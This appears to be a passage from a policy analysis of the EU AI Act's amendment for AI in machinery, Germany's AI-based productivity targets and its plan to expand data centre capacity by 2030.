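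For example, medical device law already requires manufacturers to run a quality management system. If the Commission finds that this requirement protects patients as well as the AI Act's version does, it could stop applying part of Article 17 to AI in medical devices while keeping the training data requirements. This addresses double regulation more precisely than moving a whole law to Section B, because the Commission has to identify the overlap duty by duty.

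The Commission must adopt these delegated acts by 2 August 2027. Parliament and Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three more. An act adopted on the last day might not take effect until February 2028, six months before the duties it limits start to apply.

### Later dates and a grace period

The duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as scoring workers, now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The duties for high-risk AI in products now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

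High-risk systems already on the market before the Act's start date remain exempt under Article 111(2) unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Under Recital 39, the exemption covers the whole type and model, so a company that has lawfully sold one unit before that date can go on selling identical ones without additional obligations. A supplier of scheduling software thus has a reason to launch before December 2027 and to change the product as little as possible afterwards. This reduces compliance costs, but it also rewards companies for keeping an old design when they could improve it.

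Machine makers may not benefit from this grace period. Article 111(2) limits how the AI Act applies, but the new duties for AI in machines will be in the Machinery Regulation. The omnibus has no similar exemption for existing machine models. Unless the Commission writes one into its delegated act, a robot model launched in 2027 might have to meet the new requirements a year later, while a lift with an AI system of the same age could stay on sale unchanged.

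### The robot that stops for people

Some robots, for example, stop when a person comes near. If the maker of such a robot builds in the vision system and that system keeps learning after the sale, the AI is high-risk under both the old and the new version of the law.

| Subject | Original rules | Rules since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Check by a notified body | Machinery law, from 20 January 2027 | Unchanged |
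| Limits on what the robot may learn to do | Machinery law, from 20 January 2027 | Unchanged |
| Training data, declared accuracy, AI-specific risk management | AI Act, from 2 August 2027 | Machinery law, when the delegated act applies (by 2 August 2028) |
| Quality management, monitoring after sale, incident reports | AI Act, from 2 August 2027 | Machinery law, when the delegated act applies (by 2 August 2028) |
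| Declaration of conformity | One declaration covering both laws | Declaration under machinery law |
| Information from the supplier of the AI model | Written agreement required by the AI Act | A matter for negotiation |
| Informing workers before use | Employer's duty under the AI Act | Workplace safety law and national law |
| Fines for the maker | AI Act and machinery law | Machinery law |

The robot maker no longer has to apply the AI Act's duties itself or declare that its product meets them. It still has to assess the robot's risks, compile a technical file, keep the robot within its permitted speed and space, and pay a notified body to examine the vision system. It will not know what evidence it needs about its training data until the Commission specifies it.

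EUROGIP explains that manufacturers will not, in principle, need separate conformity assessments under the AI Act and machinery law. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because the original Act had already made the AI check part of the product's own assessment. The clearer benefits are that manufacturers have to follow one law and that the Commission will have to adapt the AI requirements to machines. It is not known whether those requirements will also be lighter.

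All the product laws in Annex I got the same one-year postponement, so the robot maker would have had until August 2028 even if machinery had stayed in Section A instead of moving to Section B.

The amendment may change nothing for a robot whose vision system stops learning before the sale. The omnibus doesn't define "self-evolving", and on the narrow reading such a robot was not high-risk before the amendment and still isn't. The Commission's new requirements would not apply to it either, because they will cover only AI that is already high-risk under Article 6(1).

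### From January 2027 to August 2028

The Machinery Regulation alone will cover the AI in this robot for up to eighteen months, from 20 January 2027 until the delegated act applies. That regulation has no specific standard for training data, but a notified body can hardly assess a safety camera that uses machine learning without asking how the maker trained and tested it.

Notified bodies and makers will have to work with incomplete technical standards. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held on 27 April, participants worried that existing standards only partly cover the new AI and cybersecurity requirements. The Commission was reviewing about 670 older machinery standards and planned to restrict the use of those that fall short. A maker with a valid certificate under the old machinery directive can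 keep it, but may need a supplementary examination limited to AI, cybersecurity or both.

Under the amended law, a manufacturer can follow the AI Act's standards until there are AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, and authorities will presume that its system meets the machinery requirements for high-risk AI. This helps companies plan, because they can start working with the AI Act's standards before they know the exact wording of the delegated act. The presumption's legal value before 2028 is less clear, because the Commission has yet to write most of those requirements.

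Some machine makers had wanted to postpone the machinery rules as well. *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, a notice from IBF Solutions, which sells product safety software, reports that four European associations asked the Commission to delay the Machinery Regulation's own AI provisions by at least 24 months because their meaning was unclear. The four included associations of machine tool and construction equipment makers. In an updated paper published by March 2026, they dropped this request without giving a reason and asked only for a delay to the cybersecurity rules.

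The request for a delay weakens Siemens's description of the Machinery Regulation as a "proven framework", since parts of the industry evidently thought its AI rules were as hard to follow as the AI Act's. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) strongly opposed the delay, arguing that AI with a safety function in machines counts as high-risk "for a reason" and needs a check by a notified body. The unions have prevailed on this point so far, since the omnibus keeps both the check and its starting date.

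### Machinery makers and the Hanover pledge

The new law moderately fulfils the first part of Merz's pledge, easier AI rules, mostly by setting later dates. It fulfils the second part, taking industrial AI out of the corset, only for machinery. Even there, it does so only in the narrower sense of the German sentence, because the duties are supposed to move into another law rather than disappear.

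The law's exemption also differs in scope from the pledge. It removes robotic lawnmowers as well as factory robots from the AI Act's direct rules, but leaves much industrial equipment under them. AI that performs a safety function in a pressure vessel, or in equipment for explosive atmospheres, can still be directly subject to the AI Act. A robot that sprays paint in such an atmosphere may even fall under both regimes. Software for hiring, scoring or dismissing factory workers is not exempt, though the law allows sixteen more months for compliance.

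The amendment probably gives few companies a direct advantage. Northern Ireland still applies EU machinery law under its post-Brexit arrangements, so its authorities had to assess the change. In July its Department for the Economy (2026) explained that the amendment affects how AI-enabled machinery will be assessed and does not immediately create new obligations for all machinery. The department's *Follow Up Response from DSC Meeting* (2026) records a question citing the British government's view that "relatively few machinery products" are likely to count as high-risk. That view concerns businesses in Northern Ireland, but the same classification rules apply in Germany.

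Industry had asked for much more. From its standpoint, the reform leaves makers of lifts and medical devices with two laws to follow and only promises machine makers suitable rules. A company designing a robot for sale in 2029 knows less about its future duties than it did under the original Act, because that Act's text was finished and the new rules are not.

Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the AI Act too demanding, is also sceptical of the changes. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she calls them "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly bought time. This fairly describes the postponement and, for most factory software, the new definition. But it is too harsh on the machinery change, which replaces the applicable law, the penalties and the procedure for writing the requirements. She could still prove right about machinery if the Commission copies the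 AI Act's requirements into Annex III almost unchanged.

### The risk of weaker protection

Before the deal, BEUC and the unions had warned of weaker protection. The result is mixed for BEUC, because toys, gas appliances and medical devices stayed under the AI Act while garden machines did not. The new machinery rules must be "consistent" with the Act, which comes close to the binding guarantee industriAll Europe had asked for. This requirement may also reassure BDI, which feared stricter sector rules.

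The guarantee depends on the Commission meeting its deadline. Parliament and Council explain in recital 42 that they chose August 2028 "to avoid a legal gap", but the law has no fallback if the delegated act is late. High-risk AI in machines would then be subject only to the machinery rules that apply from January 2027, without the AI Act's direct duties or their replacement. For a lift maker, by contrast, the AI Act's duties begin in August 2028 even if the Commission has done nothing.

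Parliament and Council can each block the machinery act within two months, or four if one of them extends the period. This offers little protection against an act that is too weak, because they can't amend it, and rejecting it would leave machines with no new AI requirements until the Commission presented another version. A veto works better under Article 2(13), where blocking an act keeps the AI Act's full duties in force.

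Another concern is that machinery could become a precedent. Legislators justified the move by citing possible overlaps and the "specific nature" of the sector, and the same reasons could apply to lifts or pressure equipment. Parliament and Council would have to pass a new amendment to move another product law. Limiting individual duties under Article 2(13) needs only a delegated act, though the Commission would first have to show that protection remains equivalent. Further exemptions will depend more on how strictly the Commission applies that test than on the machinery precedent.

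The Commission also has some influence over how much AI in machines is high-risk, because Article 6(1) still relies on the Machinery Regulation's list of products that need outside assessment. Removing a category from the list could take the AI in those machines out of the high-risk class without amending the AI Act. At the expert group's April meeting, a contractor presented a study of accidents with high-risk machinery. Industry and other stakeholders asked whether the study might lead to changes in the list, and wanted any additions balanced by a review of existing categories. The Commission replied that any change would go through the usual consultation.

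### Progress by December 2026

The Commission had apparently not published a draft of the machinery act by early December 2026. To meet the deadline, it would have to send the finished act to Parliament and Council by early June 2028, or by early April if it allows for a longer objection period. BDI estimates that a company takes at least a year to put one standard into practice, which suggests that machine makers would have to know the requirements much sooner, by summer 2027.

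In April an editorial group was still drafting the official guide to the Machinery Regulation, with one subgroup working on AI. The guide could explain what "self-evolving behaviour" means, but it will not be binding. The expert group provisionally scheduled its next meeting for 22 October.

*EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a 30 July announcement by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, presents the first standard written to support the AI Act. The standard describes the quality management system that a provider of AI systems needs, whatever its sector. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it began to apply as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published the necessary decision in the Official Journal. From then on, a provider that followed the standard was legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

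All the other standards for high-risk AI were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated on 21 October 2026. The Commission had requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. The robot maker can use the finished standard to organise its quality management, but the standard does not specify how many images of people in poor light a safety camera needs, or how often the camera may fail to detect someone.

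How the standards are written has also drawn criticism. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about the EU's administration, had asked the Commission to make this work more open. Her request matters for machinery because the temporary solution lets makers rely on the AI Act's standards. The people who write those standards will help decide how reliably a robot has to recognise a worker, possibly before the Commission has finished its own requirements.

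## How AI is meant to raise German productivity

Merz's government aims for ten percent of German economic output to be "KI-basiert" (AI-based) by 2030. It set this target in the *Hightech Agenda Deutschland*, an innovation programme from the Bundesministerium für Forschung, Technologie und Raumfahrt that the cabinet adopted on 30 July 2025. The programme also aims to raise labour productivity but does not say by how much. Merz did not quantify the gains he promised in Hanover either.

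In *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz zum Auftakt der Hightech-Agenda Deutschland*, given at the launch event that October, Merz (2025) promised a roadmap with concrete milestones and indicators for each key technology. Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Technologie-Roadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) followed in May 2026, a month after the Hanover speech. It has eight milestones under the ten percent target, including 100 model projects by 2028, 4,000 AI start-ups by 2030, and AI in the core processes of more than half of small and medium-sized manufacturers by 2029. None of these milestones measures AI's share of output or labour productivity. The roadmap presents its indicators as first examples, so the government may still add one that does.

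Ten percent of German output is about €450 billion a year, but what the target requires depends on what "AI-based" means. For example, if a gearbox maker adds €10 million of value a year and uses AI to predict bearing failures on one of its ten equal production lines, the definition determines how much of that €10 million counts.

| Possible definition | What the gearbox maker contributes |
|---|---|
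| Value added by companies that develop AI | Nothing |
| All value added by companies that use AI | €10 million |
| Value added in processes that use AI | €1 million |
| Extra value added because of AI | Perhaps €20,000 |

Under the second definition, Germany had probably met the target before the cabinet set it, since the agenda reports that over 60 percent of employees already used AI at work. Only the fourth definition measures a gain in productivity. It is the hardest to apply because statisticians would have to estimate what the company would have produced without AI, for instance by comparing similar production lines.

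The agenda cites studies estimating that AI could raise value added by €300 billion to €400 billion a year, equal to 7 to 9 percent of German output in 2025. *Deutschland zum KI-Hotspot machen* (2025), a paper by the digital industry association Bitkom, whose members sell the technology, estimates up to €330 billion for generative AI alone if half of all companies use AI. These figures are estimates of what might be possible, and they are much larger than the gains that factories alone could plausibly deliver.

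### Germany's productivity problem

Labour productivity is value added per hour worked. A company's value added is its sales minus the cost of the materials, energy and services it buys from others. For the whole economy, statisticians usually divide gross domestic product (GDP) by total hours worked.

German GDP per hour worked rose by 0.4 percent in 2025, according to the Federal Statistical Office's first calculation (Destatis, *Press release No. 017 of 15 January 2026*, 2026). It had fallen by 1.2 percent in 2023 and 0.3 percent in 2024, and an hour of work still produced about 0.8 percent less than in 2021. About half of the 2025 increase came from people working less. GDP grew by 0.2 percent, while hours worked fell by 0.2 percent to 61.3 billion (Thüringer Landesamt für Statistik, 2026). Measured by gross value added, which leaves out taxes and subsidies on products, productivity grew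 by only about 0.1 percent.

Manufacturing shrank in 2025 for the third year in a row. Its price-adjusted value added fell by 1.3 percent, to about 7 percent below its 2022 level. Factories also employed fewer people, so their productivity did not necessarily fall. If total hours worked fell by more than 1.3 percent, value added per hour rose. The Destatis release gives no hourly figure for manufacturing. Destatis does report that car and machine makers faced stiffer competition in world markets. AI can help them compete if it makes their products cheaper or better. It can't do much about American tariffs or a strong euro, which Destatis also blames for weak exports.

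The problem predates the recent downturn. Labour productivity in Europe has grown much more slowly than in the United States since the early 2000s, according to a paper published by the Deutscher Bundestag. The AI Act entered into force in 2024, so it cannot have caused a gap that opened two decades earlier.

KfW's *Potenzialwachstum*, an analysis by Germany's state-owned development bank, estimates how fast the economy could grow at normal capacity. This rate has fallen from almost 2 percent in 2015 to just above zero. KfW uses a standard production function, in which output depends on labour, capital and total factor productivity, meaning how well an economy combines the other two:

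*Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)*

Here Y is output, A total factor productivity, K the capital stock, L hours worked and α the weight of capital. Output per hour can grow because A rises or because each worker has more capital. According to KfW, capital was recently the only one of the three inputs still adding to potential growth, and it added little.

AI could raise total factor productivity (A) by getting more good parts out of an existing machine, or capital (K) when a company buys a new robot. The second route depends on investment, and German investment in machinery and equipment fell by about 8 percent between 2022 and 2025. A factory that keeps its old press for another five years will not get the AI built into the new model during that time.

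Handelsblatt's *Deutschland in der Produktivitätskrise* says productivity must grow by 1.6 percent a year to offset the ageing of the population, and presents AI as one of five ways to achieve this.

### How AI can help a factory

An invented example shows the effects. A foundry pours 100,000 castings a year, scraps 5,000 and sells the rest for €10 each. It spends €550,000 on metal, energy and other purchases, which leaves €400,000 of value added. Its staff work 8,000 hours, so labour productivity is €50 an hour.

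| Change, each taken separately | Value added | Hours | Value added per hour | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap falls from 5 to 3 percent | €420,000 | 8,000 | €52.50 | 5.0% |
| Less downtime allows 2 percent more output | €408,000 | 8,000 | €51.00 | 2.0% |
| The foundry uses €10,000 less energy | €410,000 | 8,000 | €51.25 | 2.5% |
| Staff need 5 percent fewer hours | €400,000 | 7,600 | €52.63 | 5.3% |

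Reducing scrap has a large effect because the foundry has already paid for the metal and labour in a bad casting. A camera that detects a drifting mould early can therefore be worth more than its share of the work suggests. Downtime falls when software predicts that a pump will fail and the foundry replaces it overnight. In his own Hanover speech, Wildberger cited predicting machine failures as an example and claimed a tenfold efficiency gain in software.

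AI can also shorten the engineering work before production starts. According to EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (2026), Siemens estimates that digital simulations at its Erlangen factory could cut the work of preparing production of new circuit boards by up to 85 percent, and that AI-assisted production planning could lower costs by up to 20 percent. Both figures are upper limits, and Siemens sells such technology. The 85 percent also applies only to preparing production. If that step takes 4 percent of a factory's hours, the full saving frees 3.4 percent of them.

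Better-running machines do not always raise the foundry's measured productivity. The foundry needs customers for its extra castings, and German manufacturers have had trouble finding them. If it cannot sell more and keeps its staff on the same hours, workers will spend the time saved from downtime waiting for work. An AI subscription of €20,000 a year also counts as a purchase and would cancel the whole gain from less scrap. The cost of complying with AI rules can reduce the gain in the same way.

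Merz emphasised lower costs most, but lower costs do not in themselves mean higher productivity. A lower electricity price cuts a foundry's costs, but its price-adjusted productivity stays the same because an hour of work still turns the same amount of metal and power into the same number of castings.

### From one factory to the whole economy

A rough estimate of the national effect multiplies three shares:

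*national gain = share of value added × share of tasks affected × average saving on those tasks*

Manufacturing produces about 20 percent of German value added. If AI affects 30 percent of the tasks there and saves 15 percent of the cost of each, the productivity gain is 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.009, or 0.9 percent. Spread over ten years, that is about 0.09 percentage points a year. The calculation assumes that all manufacturers adopt AI and that the people and machines it frees do equally useful work elsewhere.

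The 30 and 15 percent figures are only illustrative. The economist Daron Acemoglu applied the same method to the American economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that within ten years AI would profitably take over about 4.6 percent of tasks and cut their cost by about 14 percent, for a total productivity gain of roughly 0.7 percent.

| Assumption | Share of value added | Tasks affected | Saving | Total gain | Gain per year, in points |
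|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of manufacturing | 20% | 30% | 15% | 0.9% | 0.09 |
| Companies with half of manufacturing output | 10% | 30% | 15% | 0.45% | 0.05 |
| All of manufacturing, with Siemens's upper estimate for planning costs on half of all tasks | 20% | 50% | 20% | 2.0% | 0.2 |
| Whole economy, with Acemoglu's inputs | 100% | 4.6% | 14% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Whole economy, with the inputs from the first row | 100% | 30% | 15% | 4.5% | 0.4 |

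The gain in the first row is worth about €40 billion a year at the end of the decade, roughly an eighth of Bitkom's €330 billion. It would provide about one eighteenth of the 1.6 percent a year that Handelsblatt says is needed.

*KI soll die Produktivität steigern* (Fiedler, 2026) reports on an analysis by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, which found estimates that AI will add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next ten years. Acemoglu's estimate is at the lower end. Over the decade, this would amount to a total gain of about 1 to 16 percent.

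Much of this spread comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI can do and how cheaply. Acemoglu's estimate is probably too low, because he based the share of tasks on what AI could do before 2024, and AI can do far more today. The higher estimates are reachable only if AI also changes offices, shops and hospitals. For manufacturing alone to add 1.5 percentage points a year, factories would have to become about 80 percent more productive within ten years.

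An AI policy aimed at national productivity would focus on services as much as on factories. The case for concentrating on factories rests more on exports and Germany's existing strength in machines and industrial data than on manufacturing's size.

### What happens in companies that adopt AI

The most relevant study of factories, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran et al., 2025), used US census data on tens of thousands of manufacturing companies from 2017 and 2021. Productivity initially fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points at companies that adopted AI. Companies that expect high returns adopt AI first, and correcting for this raised the estimated short-term loss to around 60 points. Because the estimate depends so heavily on this correction, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Early adopters later grew faster, and older companies struggled most.

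Such a dip can arise at the foundry. Employees have to photograph and label thousands of castings before a camera can recognise the bad ones, and operators have to learn when to trust the result. If this takes 400 extra hours in the first year, value added per hour falls from €50 to €47.62, a drop of almost 5 percent. The extra hours appear in the statistics immediately, but the benefit appears only later. Fiedler also reports that productivity could fall at first across the economy.

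Results from Europe are more encouraging. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro et al., 2026) studied more than 12,000 European companies and compared their AI use with that of similar American ones, to separate the effect of AI from the tendency of good companies to adopt it. It found that AI raised labour productivity by about 4 percent on average, with no sign of job losses in the short term. The gains were concentrated in medium-sized and large companies and were bigger where companies also invested in training, software and data. *Artificial intelligence and firm-level productivity* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2023) had already found a positive effect in German survey data from 2018, before generative AI was in common use.

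The European figure is close to the first row of the table, where a 15 percent saving on 30 percent of tasks comes to 4.5 percent per company. But it covers all sectors and many kinds of AI, so it may not hold for machine learning on a production line. The American study is closer to that case, but its data end in 2021. German factories can reasonably expect a gain of a few percent after a difficult start. For companies that begin in 2028 or 2029, that start would fall close to the government's 2030 deadline.

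### How many German companies use AI

About 12 percent of German companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 26 percent in 2025, according to the official survey. The EU average in 2025 was 20 percent. Nearly half of large German companies used AI in 2024, compared with fewer than a fifth of small ones. The figures include any use of AI in any sector, so an engineering company that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements counts as an AI user.

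A survey by Cisco, an American company that sells network equipment for connecting factory machines, gives a much higher figure. Edinger reports that 65 percent of the German industrial companies surveyed used AI in production, compared with 61 percent in the EU and 56 percent worldwide. The respondents are probably larger and more digital than the average manufacturer.

The government wants more than 50 percent of small and medium-sized manufacturers to use AI in their core processes by 2029. How far away that target looks depends on the survey. Cisco's figures put German industry as a whole above 50 percent already, but the official figures suggest that small companies are far below it, especially since the target counts only core processes. The roadmap gives no starting value, so it is impossible to tell how ambitious the target is.

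### Whether EU rules were holding companies back

The AI Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply in April 2026, so they could affect companies only by leading them to act in advance. A machine builder might plausibly have left AI out of a safety function, and a factory might have waited to buy AI until suppliers could promise that it met the rules. A count of fines or inspections would not capture either reaction.

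Use of AI in Germany more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, while the EU was agreeing on the AI Act and putting it into force. The law evidently did not stop companies from adopting AI, though they might have done so faster without it. Industrial companies in the EU were also ahead of the world average in Cisco's figures, but this is weak evidence because the average includes countries with less modern industry.

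The Federal Statistical Office asked companies in 2024 why they did not use AI. The most common reason was a lack of knowledge, cited by about seven in ten. Nearly six in ten cited uncertainty about the legal consequences, and just over half cited concerns about data protection. The answers do not show which laws the companies had in mind. They may have been unsure about copyright, or about liability when a machine makes a mistake. Exempting machinery from the AI Act would not settle those questions, and clear guidance might help more than an exemption.

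The government's own analysis in 2025 didn't list the AI Act as a weakness. The weaknesses listed by the Bundesministerium für Forschung, Technologie und Raumfahrt include the slow transfer of research into use, poor access to data, a lack of computing capacity for commercial users, and too little know-how, money and staff in smaller companies. Under data access, the ministry mentions trade secrets, risk aversion and difficulties in interpreting data protection law, which is also EU law. The ministry lists knowledge of data protection and certification as a German strength.

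The May 2026 roadmap is hard to reconcile with the image of a corset. Under the roadmap, AI "Made in Germany" should comply with the AI Act and its values, and new test centres should show that the Act is workable. Merz may have regarded this as compatible with lighter rules for industry, but two parts of the same government described the law very differently within a few weeks.

Business leaders put more weight on regulation. In October 2026, Made for Germany, the investment initiative that Merz addressed in Hanover, named high costs and regulatory burdens as obstacles to further investment, according to EconoTimes. The complaint was about regulation and investment in general.

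If the law prevented every high-risk AI system in manufacturing, Germany would lose 0.09 percent of output after ten years, or about €4 billion a year. This simple estimate assumes that a tenth of the 0.9 percent gain from AI in manufacturing depends on such systems, in line with the Commission's 2021 assumption about their share of all AI. The amended law postpones and moves duties, so it could recover only part of that loss.

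This could be too low if high-risk systems are worth more than the average. A reliable camera that lets a robot work next to people without a fence can change the layout of a whole production line, while software that predicts bearing wear leaves the layout unchanged. Researchers could test this by comparing how quickly manufacturers in the EU and the United States adopt AI for safety functions and for quality control. If the AI Act is a major obstacle, the European delay should be clearly larger for safety functions than for quality control.

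On the evidence so far, EU rules were one of several obstacles, and probably a smaller one than a lack of skills and data. Lighter rules could bring somewhat more AI into factories, but their effect on national productivity would be hard to detect.

### Data, models and help for smaller companies

Most of the government's plans for spreading industrial AI don't involve changing the AI Act. The roadmap describes data as the current bottleneck. For example, a single foundry may see two pump failures a year, too few to train a model that predicts them reliably, while a hundred foundries together see two hundred. But the foundries are competitors, and sharing pump data can reveal how much a company produces and how well its process works.

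The roadmap therefore promises that by 2030 there will be "data ecosystems" in which companies exchange data under agreed rules. It calls for counting the fields of use and the participants but sets no target for either. In Hanover, Wildberger spoke about a demonstrator for such a data space.

At the launch of the Hightech Agenda, Merz recalled that the head of Microsoft had advised him that Germans should talk less about data protection and more about using data. Microsoft had a commercial interest in this advice, since it earns money when companies process data in its cloud. The advice is also more relevant to offices than to factories, because industrial data such as a pump's vibration are not personal data. Privacy law becomes relevant mainly when machine data show how an individual employee works. For pure machine data, trade secrets and incompatible formats are bigger problems.

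To help smaller companies, the government wants to connect its existing advisory centres more closely and start "transfer lead projects", in which AI developers and manufacturers build models for a specific industry that others can copy. These measures address lack of knowledge, the obstacle companies named most often. The programme "Zukunft der Wertschöpfung" (future of value creation) is meant to fund AI in production, partly to raise productivity. All federal measures in the roadmap depend on available money.

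Germany also takes part in IPCEI-AI, an Important Project of Common European Interest. This format lets EU countries subsidise joint projects that state aid rules would otherwise restrict. The project is meant to develop specialised industrial models, largely as open-source software, and to help businesses use data across company and national borders. In his speech to Made for Germany, Merz described it as an open ecosystem that would be compatible with European law.

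*One Year of Germany's Hightech Agenda*, a July 2026 assessment by the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK), reports that businesses find many of the agenda's proposals too vague and not sufficiently geared to small and medium-sized companies. Yet the government sees the greatest potential in these companies.

On 19 October 2026, the economics and research ministries signed a declaration of intent with NVIDIA to develop "physical AI" models, which control machines and robots, for German industry. The government separately described plans for open, specialised models built on NVIDIA's Nemotron and Cosmos model families. Plattform Industrie 4.0, a network of companies, researchers, associations and politicians, is to help bring these models to smaller companies. NVIDIA says Merz urged companies at the event in Berlin to let AI systems use their data. According to EconoTimes, the announcements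 included no budget or timetable.

A machine builder could save a great deal of work by starting from a ready-made base model, because it would need to add only its own data, for example on gripping metal parts. But the partnership is in tension with the Hightech Agenda, which lists dependence on non-European suppliers as a weakness. Open models reduce that dependence because companies can adapt them and run them on their own computers, though these would probably still use NVIDIA's chips. Euronews' *Wirtschaftsministerin* (2026) reported that at the Digital Summit two weeks later, the economy minister, Katherina Reiche, described Germany as having industrial knowledge but too little computing power.

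The EU also has a draft strategy for industrial AI. Bitkom (2026) welcomed it on 30 November as a way to combine Europe's industrial strengths with AI, and asked for concrete implementation. In July, German businesses had responded similarly to their own government's agenda.

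## The plan to quadruple AI computing capacity by 2030

The German government wants companies to build more data centres to remedy the shortage of computing power. Merz gave its two targets in his speech to Made for Germany on 20 April. By 2030, Germany should double the IT connection capacity of its data centres, meaning the electrical power available to their computers, and at least quadruple the capacity that serves AI and high-performance computing (HPC), which means large simulations on supercomputers.

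Both targets come from the *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026), the data centre strategy that Germany's federal government (the Bundesregierung) adopted on 18 March. *German Government Adopts National Data Center Strategy* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes it as a non-binding framework. Private companies build most data centres, so the main thing the government can do is make building easier. Reuters accurately described the plan as one "to encourage investments".

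### The baseline and the forecast

The government took its starting figures from a study by the Borderstep Institute for the industry association Bitkom. According to Bitkom's *Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2025), German data centres and smaller IT installations had a connection capacity of 2,980 megawatts (MW) in 2025. In its slides on the study, Bitkom (2025) attributes 530 MW of this to AI and high-performance computing together, so supercomputers used only for climate simulation count towards the AI target.

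Bitkom published the 530 MW estimate in November 2025. It doesn't quite match the same study's figure of about 15 percent for the share of AI and HPC, since 530 of 2,980 MW is nearly 18 percent. The government writes of "just under 500 MW". The 2,980 MW total also includes server rooms of less than 100 kilowatts, which make up 27 percent of German capacity.

| | 2025 | Borderstep forecast for 2030 | Government target for 2030 |
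|---|---|---|---|
| AI and HPC | 530 MW | 2,020 MW | at least 2,120 MW |
| Everything else | 2,450 MW | 3,020 MW | 3,840 MW, if AI just meets its target |
| Total | 2,980 MW | 5,040 MW | 5,960 MW |

The government's AI target is only 5 percent higher than the forecast Borderstep made four months before the government adopted the strategy. Doubling total capacity is harder, because it requires 920 MW more than Borderstep forecast. If ordinary data centres grow only as fast as Borderstep expects, AI capacity would have to increase more than fivefold for the total to double.

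Quadrupling capacity in five years requires growth of about 32 percent a year. Between 2020 and 2025, German AI and HPC capacity grew from 300 to 530 MW, or 12 percent a year. To quadruple by 2030 at a steady rate, it would have to reach about 700 MW at the end of 2026 and 1,220 MW at the end of 2028. In 2030 alone, companies would have to add about 510 MW, almost as much as Germany had in 2025.

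In a speech to the Bundestag published by the German government, Wildberger said Germany had three and a half years to double its capacity, so the deadline may be late 2029 rather than 2030. Quadrupling AI capacity in four years would take growth of 41 percent a year.

The choice of baseline estimate matters more than a difference of one year. The strategy also cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that German data centres capable of running AI already had 1,600 MW in 2025. Quadrupling that would give 6,400 MW, more than the target for all data centres. The government prefers Borderstep's figures, which it considers the most comprehensive and reliable.

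### What a target in megawatts leaves out

Connection capacity measures how much electricity the computers can draw, which is a poor guide to how much they can calculate. According to Bitkom's study, standard servers became 26 percent more energy-efficient each year between 2017 and 2022. At that rate, a megawatt in 2030 would do about 3.2 times as much work as in 2025, so four times the power would provide nearly 13 times the computing, and Germany could quadruple its computing with 26 percent more power. AI chips improve at a different rate from standard servers, but their power draw is also a poor guide to their computing capacity.

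In July, the left-wing opposition party Die Linke asked the government whether it had a better indicator. In its reply, the Bundesregierung's *Monitoring des Ausbaus von Rechenkapazität* (2026), the government said it had deliberately chosen connection capacity because it is the accepted international measure and allows the best comparison. This is a reasonable defence of the unit but a weaker one of the strategy's wording, which uses "computing capacity" and "connection capacity" as if they were the same.

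The figure also does not measure how much of the capacity is used. A 100 MW data hall whose customers use 30 MW counts as much toward the target as one whose customers use all 100 MW.

The target also doesn't specify who should control the computers. More than half of German capacity is in colocation centres, whose operators rent space and power to other companies. Large international cloud providers are especially important tenants. The government says Germany depends heavily on non-European providers, which are also subject to the laws of other countries. In Hanover, Merz called for "sovereign" access to AI technology, but Germany could meet both targets even if American companies controlled the computers.

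### How much electricity the AI target would take

If 2,120 MW of AI computers ran at full power all year, they would use 18.6 terawatt-hours (TWh). German data centres used 21.3 TWh in 2025, about 4 percent of the country's gross electricity consumption, which implies a national total of roughly 530 TWh. The AI computers would use 3.5 percent of that total.

A realistic estimate has to allow for idle time and for cooling:

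*electricity per year = connection capacity × 8,760 hours × average load × PUE*

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches its computers. The German average in 2025 was 1.43, so about 14.9 of the 21.3 TWh went to the computers, or 57 percent of what they could have used at full power.

| Assumption for 2,120 MW | Load | PUE | TWh a year | Share of German consumption |
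|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers only, at full power | 100% | 1.0 | 18.6 | 3.5% |
| Full power, with average cooling | 100% | 1.43 | 26.6 | 5.0% |
| Load and cooling as in 2025 | 57% | 1.43 | 15.1 | 2.8% |
| Busy, efficient AI centres | 80% | 1.2 | 17.8 | 3.3% |

The last row is an assumption about new AI data centres, which may be busier and easier to cool than an average server room. Based on the last two rows, the AI target would require 15 to 18 TWh a year, of which the existing 530 MW probably already uses almost 4 TWh.

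The government's electricity forecast is hard to reconcile with its larger target. If data centres kept running at their 2025 load, doubling total capacity would double their consumption to about 43 TWh. In its July reply to parliament, the government expected only 31 TWh in 2030, citing a report from January 2025. Germany can meet the target within that forecast only if the new data centres use less than half as much electricity per megawatt as the existing ones.

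### What the government plans to do

The government wants to start all the measures in the strategy by March 2027 and, where possible, finish them by then. The table lists the most important measures.

| Field | Measure | Who has to act | More specific timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | New procedures for allocating grid connections | Government proposes, grid operators apply | None |
| Energy | Common technical rules for connections | Operators of the high-voltage grids, with industry | "As fast as possible" |
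| Energy | Amended Energy Efficiency Act | Government and Bundestag | 2026 |
| Energy | Compensation for carbon costs in electricity prices | European Commission has to agree | None |
| Sites | Preferred areas, such as former power stations and mines | Federal government, states, municipalities, grid operators | None |
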